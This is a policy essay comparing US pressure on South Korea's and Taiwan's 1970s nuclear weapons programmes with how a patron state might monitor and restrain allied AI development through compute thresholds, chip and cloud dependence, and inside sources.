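# Monitoring Allied AI Programmes Through Dependence and Inside Sources: What the South Korean and Taiwanese Nuclear Cases Can Teach

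## The two nuclear cases and the question they raise about AI

In the 1970s the United States learned that South Korea and Taiwan, both of which it had committed to defend, were secretly working towards nuclear weapons. It pressed them to stop, mostly in private, and both eventually did. South Korea's programme wound down in stages between 1976 and 1981, while Taiwan's lasted until 1988. In each case Washington had leverage because the government relied on it for defence, reactors and loans, and it had some knowledge of what was happening inside the institutes doing the work.

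Governments may come to want limits on AI too, such as on how powerful a system anyone may build or how armies may use it. Such limits are usually checked through treaty verification, in which the parties agree in advance to measures such as declarations, inspections and monitoring equipment. No such arrangement exists for AI. Between allies, there may be another way, similar to what Washington did in Seoul and Taipei. The stronger state in an alliance, the patron, already supplies protection and technology, and it may already know people inside the programmes it worries about. Whether this approach could work for AI as it did for plutonium depends on what happened in the two cases and on how an AI programme differs from a nuclear one.

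### Plutonium, reprocessing and safeguards

A nuclear bomb needs a material whose atoms split in a fast chain reaction, and getting that material is the hardest part of most weapons programmes. One option is enriched uranium, in which a plant has raised the share of the rare type that splits easily. The other is plutonium, which forms in a reactor as the uranium fuel absorbs neutrons. Any country with a working power reactor therefore makes plutonium, but the country cannot use it in a bomb until the plutonium is chemically separated from the uranium and intensely radioactive waste in the used fuel. This separation is called reprocessing. A country with reactors that acquires a reprocessing plant has most of what it needs to produce enough material for a bomb.

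South Korea wanted to buy such a plant from France. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976*, a collection of declassified American documents, describes an October 1975 meeting at which the South Korean ambassador argued that the plant was too small to yield weapons material. Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, replied that a year of continuous operation could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. The ambassador admitted that this was "devastating".

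Reprocessing also has a civilian use, since a power company can turn the recovered plutonium into new fuel, and South Korean officials pointed out that Japan was doing the same thing. A plant therefore did not show whether a country wanted weapons. Still, *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a memorandum from the White House aides Lodal and Elliott to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, warned that everyone would take a South Korean plant as a sign of serious weapons work, and that North Korea would ask its own allies for the same capability.

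Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. American analysts thought these checks worked tolerably well for ordinary reactors. The CIA's *South Korean Capabilities for Nuclear Weapons Development* (1975) judged that South Korea could not divert plutonium from its American reactors for any significant time without someone noticing, though with less certainty about a reactor on order from Canada.

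Safeguards, however, allowed a country to separate plutonium and store it, so long as inspectors could account for it. Hayes and Moon (2011), in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, quote a June 1978 CIA report on how a government could build up a legal stockpile and then use it "when conditions warrant the violation of safeguards". By then an inspector could only report what had already happened. This gap explains much of what Washington did next. The United States wanted to stop the plant from being built, so it had to go beyond the treaty.

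### South Korea

Park Chung-hee, the general who ruled South Korea, had begun to doubt that the Americans would stay. In early 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops there. According to the CIA's 1978 report, Park authorised a programme in late 1974 to develop nuclear weapons technology. The Agency for Defense Development, the military's research body, ran it under the code name Project 890, with separate teams for missiles, nuclear warheads and chemical warheads. That autumn, American officials noticed South Korea's attempts to buy sensitive equipment abroad.

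South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, partly because Canada made this a condition of selling it a reactor. In September its acting foreign minister refused an American demand to cancel the French plant. Seoul ended the negotiations with France in January 1976, when American support for its reactors and for the alliance was in question. Park suspended Project 890 in December 1976.

Historians disagree on which of these dates marks the end of the weapons programme. *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers*, a study of the negotiations between the supplier countries, puts the official decision to terminate it in January 1976, whereas the CIA treated January as the end of the French deal only. Some work also continued or resumed after December. The missile engineers had permission to resume by September 1977 and began test flights in April 1978, while the former warhead designers moved to conventional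 high explosives, work that would also help a later bomb project. In June 1978 the CIA found no evidence of current weapons design or of any attempt to acquire reprocessing or enrichment, but it added that even the restricted research was bringing South Korea closer to a capability it could use later. Chun Doo-hwan, who seized power in 1980 and wanted Washington's recognition, scrapped what remained.

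### Taiwan

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. Two years later Chiang Kai-shek, whose government had fled to Taiwan after losing the Chinese civil war, started a secret nuclear weapons project under his defence ministry, according to Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. Much of the work took place at the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER), officially a civilian laboratory. INER had a Canadian research reactor of the same model as the one that produced the plutonium for India's first nuclear test in 1974. In a November 1972 estimate, American intelligence analysts concluded that Taiwan meant to develop the ability to build and test a nuclear device, but doubted that it would go on to do either.

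The United States confronted Taiwan over its nuclear work three years running, as Burr (2007) reconstructs from diplomatic cables in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*. In September 1976, after an American protest about reprocessing, Taiwan promised to "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Early in 1977 American experts and an IAEA inspector found suspicious features at INER, and by May Taiwan had suspended the reactor and closed a laboratory that could have separated small amounts of plutonium. In the summer of 1978 another American team found signs of secret uranium enrichment. President Chiang Ching-kuo complained about the treatment, then gave a written assurance that his government had no intention whatsoever of developing nuclear weapons.

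The United States switched diplomatic recognition to Beijing in 1979, and its defence treaty with Taiwan lapsed. Taiwan resumed work on plutonium separation in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, INER's deputy director and a CIA informant, left for the United States with his family, and American officials soon found a new separation facility. Washington had Taiwan dismantle it and shut down the reactor for good. Cheung reports that proliferation experts think the programme was near completion, while Burr notes that Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium. Both can be true, since David Albright, who wrote a history of the programme, describes its aim as the ability to make weapons quickly on demand, without a stockpile.

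### The model as two claims

Two claims together make up the model that these cases suggest, and they can fail separately.

One claim is that dependence makes threats effective. It gives an ally's protector leverage, the ability to change the ally's conduct by threatening to withhold something it needs. South Korea needed American troops and American finance for its reactors, and Taiwan needed arms, reactor fuel and protection from China. On this view, a government in that position will give up a forbidden programme sooner than lose the things it depends on. Burr (2007), in *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case*, comes close to making this claim, saying that Taiwan's dependence for its security allowed Washington to intervene repeatedly.

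The other claim is that inside sources supply the knowledge a patron needs to make effective threats. An inside source is someone within a programme who passes information out, whether a recruited agent, a whistleblower, a seconded expert or a supplier's employee. A patron can threaten an ally on a guess, but the ally will probably deny the accusation, and the patron then has to decide whether to damage the alliance over something it cannot show. To ask for a particular laboratory to close, it has to know that the laboratory exists and roughly what goes on there. Afterwards, it needs further information to check that the laboratory has stayed closed.

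Hayes and Moon conclude that even a military dictatorship in South Korea could not run a secret weapons programme without the United States quickly realising it. Burr, however, dates Project 890 to the early 1970s and says that Park kept it secret for several years. If Park began in late 1974, Washington found out almost at once; if he began in 1971 or 1972, it missed the first two or three years. The CIA's history may partly reconcile the two versions. It describes one physicist, helped by an explosives technician, working on a weapon design from 1972, and a project of any size only from December 1974. On that reading, there was very little to find before the autumn when the Americans found it. This would be reassuring about the detection of large programmes, but not of small ones.

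Park's decision to back down in 1976 can also be explained without giving dependence the main role. Hayes and Moon think he did so mainly because the United States had demonstrated its commitment to defend him, though its threats also played a part. The CIA also noted that Project 890 was performing badly and that he had no immediate need for a bomb. Because Park gave up a failing project after the United States had reassured him, his case is weaker evidence for the power of threats than it would be if he had given up a thriving project under protest.

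Time also matters, and American estimates of how soon South Korea could build a nuclear device allowed a lot of it by modern standards. A November 1974 report gave a date of 1980, and a CIA study two months later put it at least ten years away. Washington therefore had time to take a year building a case and another year arguing.

### What an AI programme consists of

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights. The weights start as random values. During a training run, computers feed the model enormous amounts of text, compare its predictions with what comes next, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the weights encode a great deal about language, code and the world. Developers then train the model further on specific tasks, such as following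 instructions or working through long problems, and this later training accounts for a growing part of what models can do.

All this takes specialised chips, mostly designed by the American company Nvidia, which perform many multiplications at once. Compute is the processing power that goes into training or running a model, and engineers count it either in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The two measures convert easily. A chip of the generation that Nvidia brought out in 2022 performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second in a number format common for training. Ten thousand of them running for 100 days, or about 8.6 million seconds, could therefore perform

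$$10^{4} \times 10^{15} \times 8.6 \times 10^{6} \approx 8.6 \times 10^{25}$$

operations, although in practice a run gets perhaps a third to a half of that because chips spend time waiting for data. The companies at the front of the field use considerably more. Such a cluster fills a large building and draws as much electricity as a small town, which is the feature of AI that most resembles a reactor.

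A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached at the time, so the models that qualify change as AI improves. Last year's frontier model may be ordinary now, whereas a kilogram of plutonium is as useful to a bomb-maker today as it was in 1976.

Two further features of AI have no good nuclear parallel. First, the weights of even a large finished model fit on a portable drive, and anyone who copies them has the model, while the original owner keeps it too. Second, a developer can rent chips through the cloud instead of owning them, and the data centre may be in another country. An ally's programme may therefore leave little trace on the ally's territory but a good deal in the records of an American cloud company.

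The supply of chips also ties the United States to Taiwan, whose nuclear programme it once policed. Morris Chang founded the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company in 1987, a year before the INER reactor shut down. Cheung cites an estimate that the company now makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's.

### What an allied programme can look like

In both nuclear cases, the United States dealt with a government that ran its programme through state institutes, some nominally civilian and some military. A single leader in each country could order the work to stop. Allied AI work takes more varied forms.

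In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams led by Korean companies for a national effort to build home-grown foundation models (large general models on which others can build products). It helped them with chips and data, and planned to drop the weaker teams at successive reviews. The government pays part of the cost and has some influence, but private engineers build the models.

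Mistral AI is a private, investor-funded laboratory in Paris, founded in 2023, that has published the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. To make Mistral stop something, a patron would have to persuade the French government to act against a French company, or put pressure on the company directly through its suppliers and customers. Neither approach has a close precedent in the South Korean or Taiwanese case.

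A military AI project is closer to Project 890. In 2024 the French armed forces ministry set up an agency for defence AI (AMIAD) and ordered a classified supercomputer for it. Secrecy there is normal and lawful. It doesn't show whether anyone is breaking a rule, just as a reprocessing plant on its own could not show for certain whether a country was building a bomb. France is also a much less dependent ally than South Korea was in 1975, when France was selling South Korea the plant.

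### Replacing a treaty, supplementing one, or filling in until one exists

How well the model has to work depends on what job it gets.

This kind of monitoring might replace a treaty, in which case the patron alone would watch its allies and deal with violations, without inspectors or an agreed procedure. For this to work, inside sources would have to catch nearly everything that mattered, and the patron would need enough leverage over each ally able to build a dangerous system. Other countries would have to trust the patron's account of the result, and nobody would check the patron, which for AI is the country with the most advanced programmes.

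It might instead supplement a treaty, with inspectors doing the routine accounting while the patron's sources and pressure cover what the inspectors cannot see or stop. This is much closer to what happened. IAEA inspectors were already visiting INER in the 1970s, and apparently one of them told an American official in 1977 about an exit port in the reactor's fuel pond that lay outside safeguards. South Korea was a party to the NPT by the time Washington asked it to cancel the French plant. Neither case is therefore a clean test of whether leverage and informants are enough on their own.

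Or this kind of monitoring might serve only until countries have agreed on a treaty and built the means to verify it. The South Korean case partly fits this pattern. When the Americans learned of the French sale, the countries that exported nuclear technology had no common rules on safeguards for such sales, and did not agree on any until the autumn of 1975. In the meantime, the United States pressed South Korea, France and Canada. An interim arrangement can be allowed to miss more than a permanent one, provided that it catches the largest projects and does not make the eventual treaty harder to get. Some of its text may even be reused in the treaty. In December 1978 American officials were preparing a new nuclear agreement with Taiwan, and the draft came with a confidential assurance that Taiwan considered itself bound by the NPT and by the secret understandings it had reached with the United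 States since 1976.

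## Deciding what allied AI work would count as a violation

A patron has to know what it objects to before it can look for it. Under the NPT, Taiwan and, from 1975, South Korea had promised not to acquire a bomb, but Washington still had to decide which steps towards one to object to. Waiting for an assembled device would have been too late, while objecting to everything nuclear would have meant opposing the power stations that American companies were selling.

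### Where Washington drew the line

In South Korea, US officials drew the line between reactors and reprocessing. *Korean Reprocessing* (Habib and Lord, 1975), a memorandum in which two senior State Department officials set out Kissinger's choices, proposed opposing the French reprocessing plant while offering South Korea more help in other ways: training for its scientists, a share in a reprocessing plant run jointly by several countries, and low-enriched fuel, which is no use for a bomb. The department's intelligence bureau justified this line on the grounds that Park could not have a weapons capability without the plant, whatever he intended at the time.

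Taiwan's limits were much more detailed. In a secret exchange of notes in the spring of 1977, it agreed to end all fuel-cycle work "involving or leading to weapons-useable materials", including plutonium handling, uranium enrichment and the production of heavy water, which lets a reactor run on unenriched uranium. The American demand also had a catch-all clause that, in Burr's summary, barred Taiwan from any activity that, "upon consultation with the U.S.", turned out to have a use in developing a nuclear explosive.

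That left INER's scientists needing to know what work they could still do. The State Department's *The Taiwan Research Reactor* (1977), a cable of 22 December with the terms for restarting the reactor, reviewed the research programme that INER's director had presented in June and objected to only two kinds of work. The first was the design of heavy-water reactors. INER could continue paper studies and conceptual designs, but could go no further until the two governments had agreed on a type of design that would be hard to misuse. The second was the chemical analysis of used fuel. Analysing a sample means dissolving it and separating its contents, which is reprocessing on a tiny scale, so this work had to wait for a definition that distinguished analysis from reprocessing. The Americans also recorded their understanding that INER had stopped separating americium, an element that builds up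 in ageing plutonium, from its plutonium. Under the terms, INER would help to develop a fuel of about 20% enrichment, and the reactor would switch to that fuel if the research showed this to be practicable.

These terms mostly describe physical activities at a known site, so an inspector could check them, but they did not clearly cover all enrichment research. The signs of enrichment that an American team found in the summer of 1978 came from research on laser isotope separation, which uses lasers to enrich uranium. In the State Department's *Follow-Up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978), Secretary of State Cyrus Vance conceded to President Chiang that it might not have been clear whether this work was acceptable, and that Taiwan had not deliberately evaded the agreement. The ambassador's talking points then argued that the 1977 text covered "capabilities" as well as production, that some laser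 work might fall in a "grey area", and that all of it therefore had to stop.

The ambassador had instructions not to give Chiang a list if he asked what other research worried the Americans. He was to say that any further uncertainty could end American nuclear exports, and that Taiwan should review all its nuclear research itself. This vagueness helped Washington, because scientists who don't know where the limit is tend to stay well short of it. But a vague limit is harder to enforce, since a patron that has never said exactly what it forbids will have trouble showing others that an ally has violated its terms.

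### A civil purpose leaves intent in doubt

South Korean officials said the French plant was for study only. American intelligence analysts thought the programme aimed either at a bomb or at the ability to make one at short notice, but could not say which. The State Department's science bureau suggested that Park might not have decided. According to Habib and Lord, it questioned how far Washington could "legitimately go in pressing Korea" over a small plant that was, on its face, consistent with peaceful use. Intent was also unclear in Taiwan. Around 1978 Gerard Smith, President Carter's ambassador for non-proliferation, asked what doubts remained. A colleague replied that there was a lingering suspicion of continuing "bomb-related work", but that "it is not clear that it is intended to be so related".

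American officials dealt with this partly by asking whether the civil explanation made economic sense. Lodal and Elliott noted that South Korea's power stations would not need reprocessing for several years, if ever. This suggested a military purpose, but about fifteen other countries without nuclear weapons either had small reprocessing plants or planned them. The intelligence on its weapons programme set South Korea apart from these countries.

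The economic question hardly helps with AI. A company that trains a more capable model can sell it to banks, hospitals and software firms, so nearly every frontier model has a legitimate commercial purpose. A model that finds security flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker, and an ally's government may not yet know which use matters most to it. A workable line therefore probably has to be based on what people do, whatever their reasons, as Washington's eventually was with the lasers.

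### What could serve as the line for AI

Most proposals start with compute because it can be counted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. The treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs above $10^{22}$, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 top-end chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites.

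To enforce such a line, an observer has to know where the chips are and what they have been doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work and a verifier reruns part of that work to check the register. The data centre and the verifier then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Without the ally's cooperation, an observer can only make estimates from the building and its electricity supply. A developer could avoid detection by spreading one run across several modest sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. It could also move effort into the later stages of training, which a limit on the initial run does not count. Scher and Thiergart treat the size of the initial run as a stand-in for risk, but say it is only "sometimes" a good one.

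A measured dangerous capability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, is much closer to what a patron fears. To check for it, the observer has to test the model itself, which requires confirming that the ally has handed over the right model, keeping each side's secrets from the other, and having a test that measures the danger properly. Scher and Thiergart think chips that run only code approved by both sides could help with secrecy, though current ones may not withstand a determined state. They consider the science of testing immature. An ally could cross this line undetected by never running the test, submitting a weaker version of the model, or training the model further afterwards. A test also finds the capability only after the model exists, which is like objecting to a nuclear programme once the plutonium is out of the fuel.

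Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, is an appealing place to draw a line because it might make the other lines useless. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the worry that better software could produce still better software, so that a shortage of chips would no longer limit progress. Others doubt that this would happen so easily. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that University of Chicago researchers found the biggest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

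Either way, this line would be very hard to monitor. An observer would need the laboratory's internal records of which experiments the models designed and ran, and how closely people supervised them. From outside, the building and its power use could look the same as before. Engineers hand over tasks to the models one after another, so the violation would have no clear date. Outsiders would have a record only if the ally's researchers were renting an American model, because the American supplier would hold the logs.

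Releasing a model's weights is the opposite case, since publication is public by nature and people around the world would notice within hours. By then they would also have copied the files, and nobody can recall them. To act in time, the patron would have to hear about the decision beforehand, probably from someone in the company. It would also miss a quiet transfer to a partner firm or a friendly government. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing the weights so well that they cannot leave one data centre, and then watching that data centre, but the ally would have to agree to both. (Whether anyone can later confirm that an owner has deleted a set of weights is a separate problem.)

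The remaining candidate, military use, is the closest to the idea behind safeguards, which is that civil material must not end up in weapons. Safeguards can work because plutonium that goes into a bomb is missing from the store, but officers can copy a civilian model and leave the original in place. They can then train the copy further on secret data and run it on a classified network, and the original developers may never find out. Only someone inside the armed forces could report this use. The patron would also be objecting to something that its own forces do.

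Compute is the only one of the five that an outsider can count before the dangerous model exists, so people keep returning to it despite its main defect.

### Why a compute line drifts

A threshold set in training operations corresponds to a given level of ability only for a while. Developers find better training methods and prepare better data, so each year they need fewer operations to reach the same level. Estimates of how fast this algorithmic efficiency improves vary enormously.

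The usual reference is a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell about threefold a year in models from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025, included the later stages of training, and found a fall of 16 to 60 times a year. It measures the compute needed to reach a level that somebody else has already reached, which is the relevant quantity for most allies. A commenter on the forum version gave several reasons for thinking the figure too high. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates "several times" a year, possibly ten or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could shift some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year.

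Suppose a patron and its ally agree on a line of $10^{26}$ operations, the level above which a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, wanted developers to report their training runs. If efficiency improves by a factor $g$ each year, then after $t$ years a developer can reach the same ability with

$$C(t) = \frac{10^{26}}{g^{t}}$$

operations. With threefold gains, two years bring this down to $10^{26}/9$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$. With sixfold gains, a middling reading of "several times", it is $10^{26}/36$, or about $2.8 \times 10^{24}$. A run that would have occupied about 11,600 chips for 100 days at full speed then takes roughly 1,300 chips in the first case and 320 in the second. At 60 times a year the answer would be three chips, which is hard to believe and suggests that nobody should extend that rate over two years.

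The patron can lower the line on a schedule, but it has to guess the rate. If it plans for threefold gains a year and they are actually sixfold, its line will be four times too high after two years. If it plans for sixfold gains and they are actually threefold, it will ban work that is no more dangerous than what it used to allow. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which is about two years' progress at once. They conclude that a compute limit fails unless governments also restrict research on training methods. That would bring the patron back to something like the INER list, with officials deciding which papers a laboratory may work on.

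Recent models show this drift. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capability score and publishes it alongside estimates of training compute. Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, scores 147 with an estimated $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month later, scores 150 with $6.6 \times 10^{25}$. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 with $5.8 \times 10^{24}$. A threshold of $10^{26}$ operations would have covered Grok 4 and missed the other two, which were about as capable. The comparison is rough, since Epoch AI marks the compute figures for the two American models as speculative and the margins of error on all three scores overlap. Grok 4's training may also have been unusually inefficient. Even so, error is unlikely to explain all of the 86-fold difference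 in compute between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5, given their nearly equal scores.

Drift may be slower for a small programme. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), much of the measured gain may come from the growth of compute itself, because some improvements help mainly in large runs. An ally with few chips might then see much less than a threefold gain each year.

But such an ally does not need to train a model from scratch, because anyone can download an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.5. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. *How far behind are open models*, which compares public tests with private ones, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so the real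 gap may be closer to seven or eight months.

An ally that starts from a downloaded model benefits from compute that somebody else used, and its own further training may be a small fraction of the total. Whoever defines a violation has to decide whether the earlier compute counts. If it does, a university that fine-tunes a large downloaded model could be in violation. If it doesn't, the rule misses the cheapest route to a strong model. It also makes little sense to punish an ally for having what anyone can download, so in practice the rule would matter only for models that are ahead of the open ones, which trail by some months. The South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear cases did not raise this problem, because no third country was giving plutonium away in the 1970s.

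### No promise to hold an ally to

Washington's demands in Seoul and Taipei went beyond the NPT, but they rested on it. The governments argued over whether a particular plant or laboratory was consistent with a promise already made, and Chiang answered in those terms in his written assurance of 1978. America's allies have made no comparable promise to limit AI development. The European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold, but a developer that crosses it takes on duties such as testing and reporting, and may continue its work. If Washington accused France of allowing too large a training run, Paris could confirm the run and reply that it had broken no commitment.

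One could reply that a strong enough patron can impose a line anyway, and the nuclear record gives this some support. Lodal and Elliott told Kissinger that South Korea had recently accepted "our tortured interpretation" of a bilateral agreement, under which the United States could veto the reprocessing of fuel from reactors it supplied. Seoul needed the reactors, so a weak legal argument was enough. Canada had got South Korea to ratify the NPT as a condition of sale. The United States could similarly write a limit on training runs into its terms for selling chips or cloud computing.

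However, Canada could ask for a signature on a treaty that already existed and that dozens of other countries had joined. An AI patron would have to draft the commitment itself and then get the ally to accept it, which would amount to negotiating a small treaty between the two. Even with the NPT in place, Habib and Lord warned that South Korea might accuse the United States of violating Article IV, which protects the peaceful use of nuclear energy. They also recalled the reactor at Dimona in Israel, which had not joined the NPT. Israel restricted what American inspectors could do there, and Washington eventually abandoned the visits so as not to seem to vouch for the reactor. Israel differed from South Korea in other ways too, so the comparison proves little on its own, but it is the closest example in these documents of a patron trying to enforce a limit without a treaty, and the attempt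 failed.

Other suppliers could also undermine a limit that only the patron has set. In 1975 the exporting countries were about to agree on reprocessing controls much looser than those Washington wanted from Seoul. Lodal and Elliott saw that South Korea might then buy a plant from West Germany under the agreed rules, and that the United States would find it harder to object. For AI, the alternative supplier could be a website that offers a Chinese model.

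South Korea also raised the question of equal treatment by pointing to Japan. The NPT at least partly addressed the larger inequality between countries with and without the bomb, because it recognised five nuclear-armed states and committed them to negotiate towards disarmament. No agreement gives the United States a similar recognised position in AI. If it limited France to training runs of $10^{26}$ operations while American companies used far more, it would have to defend the difference again every time it lowered the limit.

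## Listing what an ally depends on, and what it could withhold in return

If an ally has made no treaty promise to limit its AI work, a patron that wants limits has to rely on what it can withhold. A careful government would begin by listing each thing the ally buys or receives, who supplies it, how soon the ally would feel its loss, and where else the ally could get it.

### The inventory in the 1970s

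South Korea and Taiwan were both counting on nuclear power to replace imported oil, and American companies designed nearly all their reactors. Taiwan ordered six, all American, while South Korea bought its first two from Westinghouse and its third from Canada. The American reactors ran on enriched uranium, and the United States produced most of the supply for sale outside the communist countries. A fuel embargo would have worked slowly, because a reactor of this type replaces only about a third of its fuel at a time, roughly once a year. It would still have hurt eventually, since Taiwan's reactors produced about half of its electricity by the mid-1980s.

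The Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, was to help pay for South Korea's reactors. By refusing a loan, it could stop a future plant but not one already running. Withholding arms would take effect sooner. When Nixon withdrew the 20,000 troops, he promised Seoul $1.5 billion over five years to modernise its forces, and an air force that loses its supplier of spare parts can keep flying for months at most. The United States could withdraw its security guarantee overnight, and no other country was offering a replacement.

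Apart from the reprocessing plant, which France was willing to sell, neither ally had a good alternative for most of these things.

### What an AI programme needs from abroad

Chips are the closest counterpart to reactor fuel. Washington uses export licences to control who may buy Nvidia's chips, and the other leading designers, AMD and Google, are also American. But chips keep working for years, whereas reactor fuel is used up, so an embargo would stop the ally from adding chips without shutting down those it already has.

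The efficiency gains that make a compute line drift also help an ally under embargo. If efficiency triples each year, after two years the 10,000 chips in the earlier example could match a run nine times as large as they could manage at the start, or about $7.7 \times 10^{26}$ operations at the original efficiency. The ally would still fall far behind the leading companies over those two years, since Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grows four to five times a year. A chip embargo is therefore a serious threat to an ally that wants to compete with American companies, but a much weaker one to an ally that only wants to reach a particular dangerous capability. The gains may be smaller for a programme with few chips, and some chips will fail without replacement, but neither effect seems large enough to change this conclusion.

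Substitutes exist, though more for running models than for training them. South Korean start-ups such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI design their own AI chips. A French and a Dutch company are preparing a joint server with a European processor and accelerator, according to IO+'s *France and the Netherlands want EU to build its own AI hardware* (2026). China's Huawei sells training chips, but an ally that bought them would create a separate dispute with Washington. Switching also takes work, since moving from Nvidia to AMD or Intel can require extensive rewriting of code, according to a Stanford University study, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026).

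Chipmaking equipment matters only to the few allies that make advanced chips, chiefly South Korea and Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply much of the rest, as does Japan's Tokyo Electron. Installed machines would keep running after a cut-off, but they need parts and visiting engineers, so output would probably suffer within months.

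A cloud provider can close an account within a day. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him, though Microsoft denied cutting off the court itself. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, which, as Meinhardt and colleagues observe, implies that such an order is possible. European companies such as OVHcloud and STACKIT can take over ordinary computing, but a laboratory that rents thousands of AI chips for a training run would have trouble finding as many elsewhere at short notice.

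Access to frontier models can also end at once, as the suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed. The loss would hurt a national AI programme less than it would hurt businesses that had built products on those models, because the programme's engineers could switch to open-weight models a few months behind the frontier. Several national projects already start from foreign open models. Taiwan's TAIDE further trains models from Meta and Google, and the first version of the UAE's K2 Think was made by further training Alibaba's Qwen. South Korea's foundation-model competition required independence from foreign models, and in January 2026 the science ministry dropped the internet company Naver from it after Naver used a component from Qwen.

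Capital has become a weaker lever than it was when South Korea needed American loans. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that Mistral's largest shareholder is ASML, which has invested €1.7 billion for a stake of around 11%. The European Commission is working on a fund that could buy shares in AI and chip companies. The UAE has money to lend. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* puts the expected cost of the campus that Abu Dhabi is building with American partners at more than $30 billion.

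Military protection has changed least since the 1970s. It is still the hardest thing for an ally to replace, and the one a patron would be most reluctant to withdraw over a training run. An ally may still take a threat to withdraw it seriously if its patron already treats defence as something to trade. *Taiwan's Fate* (Pashya, 2026) reports that Trump has described American arms packages for Taiwan as a bargaining chip.

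### Four allies compared

Few companies or governments publish how many AI chips they have installed, so the chip figures are mostly orders and plans. South Korea's competition authority published the American share of the country's cloud market, and Synergy Research tracks the share for Europe as a whole. For Taiwan and the UAE, the table names the companies involved instead of giving a share.

| Ally | AI chips ordered or planned | American place in the cloud | National model projects | American protection | What the US gets from it |
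|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Over 260,000 from Nvidia, announced October 2025 | Amazon 62%, Microsoft 12% (2021) | State-backed contest between company teams | Treaty and about 28,500 troops | Advanced memory |
| Taiwan | 10,000 in a joint project of Foxconn, Nvidia and the government (2025) | Amazon and Google run data centres on the island | TAIDE, built on open American models | Arms sales, but no treaty | Most of its advanced chips |
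| France | Mistral's order for 18,000 (2025); a planned 240 MW site at Béthune (IO+) | Three American companies hold about 70% of the European market (2025) | Mistral, a private company | NATO member with its own nuclear weapons | Little directly |
| UAE | 1 GW planned within a 5 GW campus (The National) | Microsoft works with the local company G42 | Falcon; K2 Think | Hosts American forces, but has no mutual defence treaty | Capital, sites and electricity |

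If each chip takes about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the Béthune site could power around 120,000 chips and the UAE's first gigawatt around 500,000. South Korea's order includes about 50,000 chips for the government, which perform some $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second each. Working together at full speed, they could reach the $10^{26}$ line of the previous section in

$$\frac{10^{26}}{5 \times 10^{4} \times 2.5 \times 10^{15}} \approx 8 \times 10^{5} \text{ seconds},$$

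or a little over nine days. In practice the government will spread them over several sites and many users, so nobody should read this as a forecast. It does mean that the patron's strongest moment comes before delivery, when it can still attach conditions to the sale. Once the chips have arrived, it can threaten only to withhold the next generation.

*Visions of Sovereign AI*, by Brause and Mulani, rates countries on how much they control their AI supplies and how well they could maintain them through a shock. It calls South Korea and the UAE "partially sovereign", and describes the EU and the UK as only beginning to reduce their dependence. The UAE's rating seems generous, at least from a patron's point of view, because a campus of American chips with OpenAI and Oracle as partners gives Washington several ways to interfere.

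### What "sovereign AI" changes

Many governments now want AI that they control, and American companies sell products that promise it. Meinhardt and colleagues examined the "sovereign" offers of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and concluded that they often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on these companies. Critics call this "sovereignty washing". A patron that relies on leverage might welcome the finding, but the patron still needs to examine how each offer changes the dependence.

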